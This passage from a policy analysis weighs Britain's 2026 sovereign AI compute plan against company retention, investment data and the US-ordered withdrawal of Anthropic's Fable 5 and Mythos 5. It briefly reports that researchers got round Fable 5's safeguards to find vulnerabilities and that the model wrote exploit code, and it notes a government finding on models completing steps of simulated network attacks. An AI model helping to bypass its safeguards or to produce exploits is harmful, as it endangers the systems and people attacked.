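The strategy could still pay off with a market share far below 5%. Even 0.1% of a trillion-dollar market is $1 billion a year, and two-thirds of the plan's £1.1 billion buys a supercomputer that researchers would want anyway. Ministers can learn very little from the $50 billion figure about whether the plan is worth its cost. They would need an estimate of how much extra revenue the plan will generate, and they do not appear to have published one.

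### Does computing keep companies in Britain?

Ministers also want to stop promising companies from leaving. Kendall argued in *24 Months*, a post she wrote soon after launching the plan, that Britain had good companies in the internet and mobile booms but they "sold early, moved abroad, or were out-muscled" by rivals with more help at home. Free computing and early orders are meant to reach a company around when it would otherwise start looking to America for chips, money or customers.

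Kendall's main example is Inmos, a Bristol chip company that James Callaghan's Labour government backed in the 1970s. She calls this a "brave procurement decision", but the state bought shares in Inmos, not its chips. The results were also mixed. Margaret Thatcher's government sold the company in 1984, and it ended up in a Franco-Italian group. But many of its engineers stayed around Bristol, and Kendall credits Inmos with the industry that later produced Graphcore. Acorn is a better precedent for public buying. It made the BBC's home computer in the 1980s, which the government subsidised schools to buy, and its engineers later designed the first Arm chip.

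No published study appears to separate computing from the other reasons British technology companies sell or move, and the best-known cases differ. DeepMind best supports the government's argument, because its co-founder Demis Hassabis has cited Google's computing power as one attraction of selling to Google in 2014. Graphcore had plenty of computing but too few customers, so an early public order might have helped. Arm's shareholders accepted a high price from SoftBank in 2016, and access to GPUs would not have changed their decision.

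Computing plays a fairly small part in the government's own diagnosis. In its plan, the government says chip companies lack money for prototypes, access to design software and pilot factories, somewhere to test a complete system, and large investors willing to wait. Others put different obstacles first. Saran concluded that Britain must sort out startup funding. *Trump’s Anthropic Kill Switch is the AI Wake Up Call Britain Needs*, from the lobby group Startup Coalition, blamed high energy prices and outdated regulation. One founder who replied to Kendall complained of two years of proposals and meetings without being able to "get through the door". That is a single, unverified complaint, but it is about slow officials, a problem more chips would not fix.

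Companies with public backing don't have to use public computers either. *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of ‘sovereign AI’ Strategies* (Chandler, 2026) reports that Ineffable Intelligence, which Sovereign AI has invested in, signed an agreement to develop its models on Google Cloud. This weakens the government's case less than it might seem to, because a company can rent American computers for years and still keep its researchers and headquarters in London.

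An order for chips probably keeps a company in the UK longer than a grant of GPU hours does, because the company's engineers will have to maintain the hardware for years, while the grant runs out in months. But Fractile was already expanding in London and Bristol in May, long before it won its contract, so the order did not cause that expansion.

### Do private investors avoid these companies?

The UK government argues in the plan that chips are slow and expensive to develop, so many hardware companies run out of money in a "valley of death" between a working prototype and a product with customers. It also argues that market forces alone are unlikely to get them through this stage.

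Economists call it a market failure when a project would be worth more to the country than it costs, but investors can't collect enough of the benefit to pay for it. High cost and high risk aren't enough to show this, since investors also turn down projects that aren't worth funding. A new chip might qualify because its designers train engineers who later start other companies, or because every buyer is waiting for another to go first.

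The money raised in 2026 is evidence against a general shortage of funding. Four companies backed by Sovereign AI (Fractile, OLIX, Callosum and Agon) raised about £1 billion between them during the year, most of it apparently private. The number of British semiconductor firms rose from 210 to 297 in two years. Kendall put "tech and AI investment" in the UK at £13 billion for the first part of 2026, but she gave no breakdown, and the total may include data centres as well as startups.

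However, that money went to very few companies. Fractile alone accounts for about two-thirds of the £1 billion, while Lumai raised only about £8 million in its 2025 round. A large compute award changes what a company with little funding can attempt. Cosine, for example, had raised $8 million in total by June, and its 500,000 GPU hours are worth about £2.3 million at Sovereign AI's valuation, or about 40% of that total.

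The state first promised to buy novel chips in November 2025, and ministers could reply that private investors followed its lead. The promise may have helped, but investors put almost £900 million into Fractile and OLIX in 2026, when the state was offering at most £150 million to winners it had not yet chosen.

A better reply is that investment booms end, and can end before a chip is finished. A public buyer is most valuable when private money is scarce, which would be a reason to hold back some of the later £250 million for a slump. This reply also favours the Scaling Inference Lab over large contracts for well-funded firms, because no single investor has much reason to pay for tests that help every buyer.

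### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The security argument is that a country should be able to keep important services running if a foreign company or government cuts off supply. An example came from the United States four days after Starmer's announcement.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 June | Starmer announces the compute strategy |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for selected security partners |
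| 12 June | The US government bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic switches them off for everyone |
| 26 June | The US government lets selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The US government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The order covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all customers. *What Trump’s Anthropic AI ban means for Britain* (Key, 2026) reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to respond.

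US officials acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had got round Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic says it later tested several weaker models and all of them could produce the same demonstration. The company had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, but it added a filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time.

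The British government lobbied for an exemption and did not get one. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reported that a source had told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of special treatment. Narayan said that the most advanced AI in the world had been "cut off for everyone in Britain" and cited this as a reason to build sovereign capability, but Americans had lost access too. City AM also reported that officials had wanted to make Anthropic withdraw the models altogether and had not particularly meant to target Britain or Europe.

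The practical damage to most British users seems to have been small. Fable 5 had been out for only three days, and Key judged the disruption "minimal". Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirmed that all its other models stayed available. Thoughtworks, a technology consultancy, cites a team that had relied almost entirely on Fable 5 for coding and moved to OpenAI's Codex within hours. Chandler found some British business owners who reported disruption, but nobody appears to have measured the cost. A withdrawal after a year of use, when hospitals and banks had built the model into their systems, would be far worse.

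### Would British supercomputers have helped?

Hazell, who works for the centre that runs Isambard-AI, called the episode "the entire case for sovereign AI in a single event". The episode is a much better argument for a British model than for a British supercomputer. Running a model requires chips and a copy of its weights (the trained parameters). Bristol had the chips, but the order would have stopped Anthropic from handing over the weights.

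British researchers could have run a different model. One candidate was Kimi K2.7, which matched Fable 5 in Anthropic's tests of the reported flaws. Its developer, the Chinese company Moonshot, generally lets anyone download its models, and a downloaded copy keeps working whatever the US or Chinese government decides. But researchers had little need for one in June, because users could still use Anthropic's older models or switch to a competitor. AIRR's rules would also have stopped companies from using the public machines to serve their customers.

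Open models may be a less secure fallback than they look. The United States has reportedly considered restricting domestic access to Chinese open models. The University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) points out that if the United States asked allies to do the same, the main supply and the backup would both depend on the US government.

Public machines would matter more if Britain lost American models and cloud services for months. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits on about 12 of Isambard-AI's chips, so the whole machine could hold about 450 copies. If each copy served 100 people at a time, about 45,000 could use it at once. That might cover the intelligence agencies, cyber defenders and some hospital specialists, but far from the whole public sector. Officials would have to decide beforehand which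 services came first, store suitable models and practise switching to them. The government does not appear to have published a plan for any of this on AIRR.

Most of the AI computing in Britain would be no help in such a crisis. The country hosts about 4% of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over only about 0.1%, according to Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026). Foreign cloud companies run most of the rest through a "control plane", the software that controls who can log in and starts or stops the servers. If a company closed it to British users, they could not use the company's chips, even those in Slough or London.

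AIRR's planned expansion amounts to growth of about 82% a year, so it will raise the 0.1% share of world capacity only if that capacity grows more slowly. A small share may still be enough for emergencies, because the amount of computing the priority services need does not depend on how much the rest of the world has.

Alderson argues in *Is datacentre sovereignty really that important?* that location gives a country almost no control when a private company owns the machines, and that the government should secure computing by contract, wherever the data centre is. The first point does not apply to AIRR, which is under public control. The second looks weaker after June, because the export order overrode the contracts of Anthropic's customers.

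### Can a middle power bargain for access?

Kendall's answer to this was the leverage she had called for in a speech in April. The government release on the speech, reposted by Caithness Business as *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI*, describes focusing on a few things "so crucial that we can never be cut out".

Foreign policy analysts make the same argument for middle powers generally, the advanced economies that cannot match the United States or China. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) says that reliance on closeness to Washington "looks less sensible with every passing day". Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that the White House now judges partners by how they can help America win the AI race. According to Key, *Europe 2031*, a report by European researchers and investors, expects demand for AI to outgrow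 the supply of computing. Countries with nothing to trade would then be priced out or denied access. The report imagines a ranking of allies in which Britain is near the top because of its intelligence partnership with the United States.

Britain's existing strengths have so far brought it little benefit. Its AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release, but the country still lost access along with everyone else. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September without first giving it to the Institute, although comparable American bodies did receive it. This was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the Institute before launch, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Anthropic has not publicly explained the decision.

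Supporters of the hardware plan can take this as evidence for their side. Expertise in testing is useful to an American company, but the United States has its own testers. A chip that nobody else can make would be harder to replace. No British company has such a chip yet, and even if one did, withholding it would work slowly because American customers could keep using the chips they already had. Chips could therefore give Britain some leverage in a negotiation lasting years, but they would have made no difference to a dispute that ended in less than three weeks.

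Some critics think the idea overestimates Britain's importance. In City AM's *UK is of 'marginal relevance'*, the former deputy prime minister Nick Clegg called the debate "slightly dishonest" and said that nobody in their right mind would train a large language model in the UK. Clegg sits on the board of Nscale, which builds data centres, and was speaking in April, before the hardware plan. His criticism applies less to the plan than to Cosine, because most of the specialised hardware is for running models that are already trained.

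Researchers at the University of Surrey would rather the UK negotiated guarantees of access with other governments, because commercial contracts offer too little protection. But guarantees between governments can lapse as well. The UK and the United States signed a Tech Prosperity Deal in 2025, and Chatham House notes that it is now reportedly on hold.

Surrey's paper also contains a more hopeful precedent. Europe paid for its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, because America might deny it access to GPS. Galileo was expensive and duplicated GPS, but Europe no longer needs America's permission to use satellite navigation. On this view, a country gains bargaining power by having a tolerable alternative, even if nobody else needs it. For Britain, that alternative would be a store of open models and enough British-controlled chips to run them, which it could have much sooner than an indispensable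 chip company.

The Oxford researchers want to go further and develop advanced models jointly with countries such as Canada, France, Japan and South Korea. They cite Airbus and the European physics laboratory CERN as examples. Sharing the cost would make a large training run possible for countries that could not afford one alone. The partners would first have to agree where to put the machines, whose companies could use the results and what to do if one member wanted to restrict exports. Those negotiations could easily outlast several generations of AI models.

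### What else could the money buy?

For startups that build models, the simplest alternative is more ordinary computing, though buying it would not help British chip designers. The £146.8 million committed to three chip companies in December would buy about 31 million GPU hours at £4.67 each, more than the startups' doubled share of AIRR would provide in three years. At £2 an hour, it would buy 73 million, enough to grant every request that Sovereign AI had received by June.

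Chatham House would put emergencies first. It recommends enough computing in Britain, under national control, to run critical services, with any surplus going to startups, universities and joint projects with other middle powers. AIRR is primarily a research service, though the state can interrupt it for urgent national needs. Chatham House also expects access to models to matter less than the obstacles to using them, such as slow grid connections, too few laboratories and health records scattered across separate NHS systems. The Tony Blair Institute, writing before the plan, likewise wanted Britain to build the infrastructure for using AI throughout society rather than compete to train frontier models.

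The University of Cambridge's AI programme, in its brief for the Bennett School (2025), recommended combining public computing with developing open-source models and having public institutions adopt them. This would cost little extra because the machines already exist. The government could, for example, reserve some GPU hours for adapting open models to the needs of hospitals or councils and let everyone use the results, though startups hoping to sell similar models might object to the competition.

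Researchers at the University of Surrey argue that, for security, a pound spent on basic protection for critical infrastructure currently does more good than a pound spent on training an advanced model. They cite the National Cyber Security Centre, which found that the best public models could complete more than half the steps of a simulated attack on a company network for about £65 an attempt. But the real attacks documented so far exploited unpatched software, default passwords and services exposed to the internet, all of which an organisation can fix without owning any GPUs.

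Data centre companies want cheaper electricity. The British Industrial Competitiveness Scheme is due to cut power costs for some energy-intensive industries by up to £40 per megawatt-hour, but Compare the Cloud's *UK Sovereign AI Push Runs Into Its Own Energy Policy* reports that it excludes data centres. Nebius plans to have 65 megawatts of AI capacity in Britain by 2027. If all of it ran at full power, the same relief would cost about £23 million a year, so the money for the December chip contracts would cover a little over six years. Without conditions, though, the subsidy would help Nebius's foreign customers as much as British startups.
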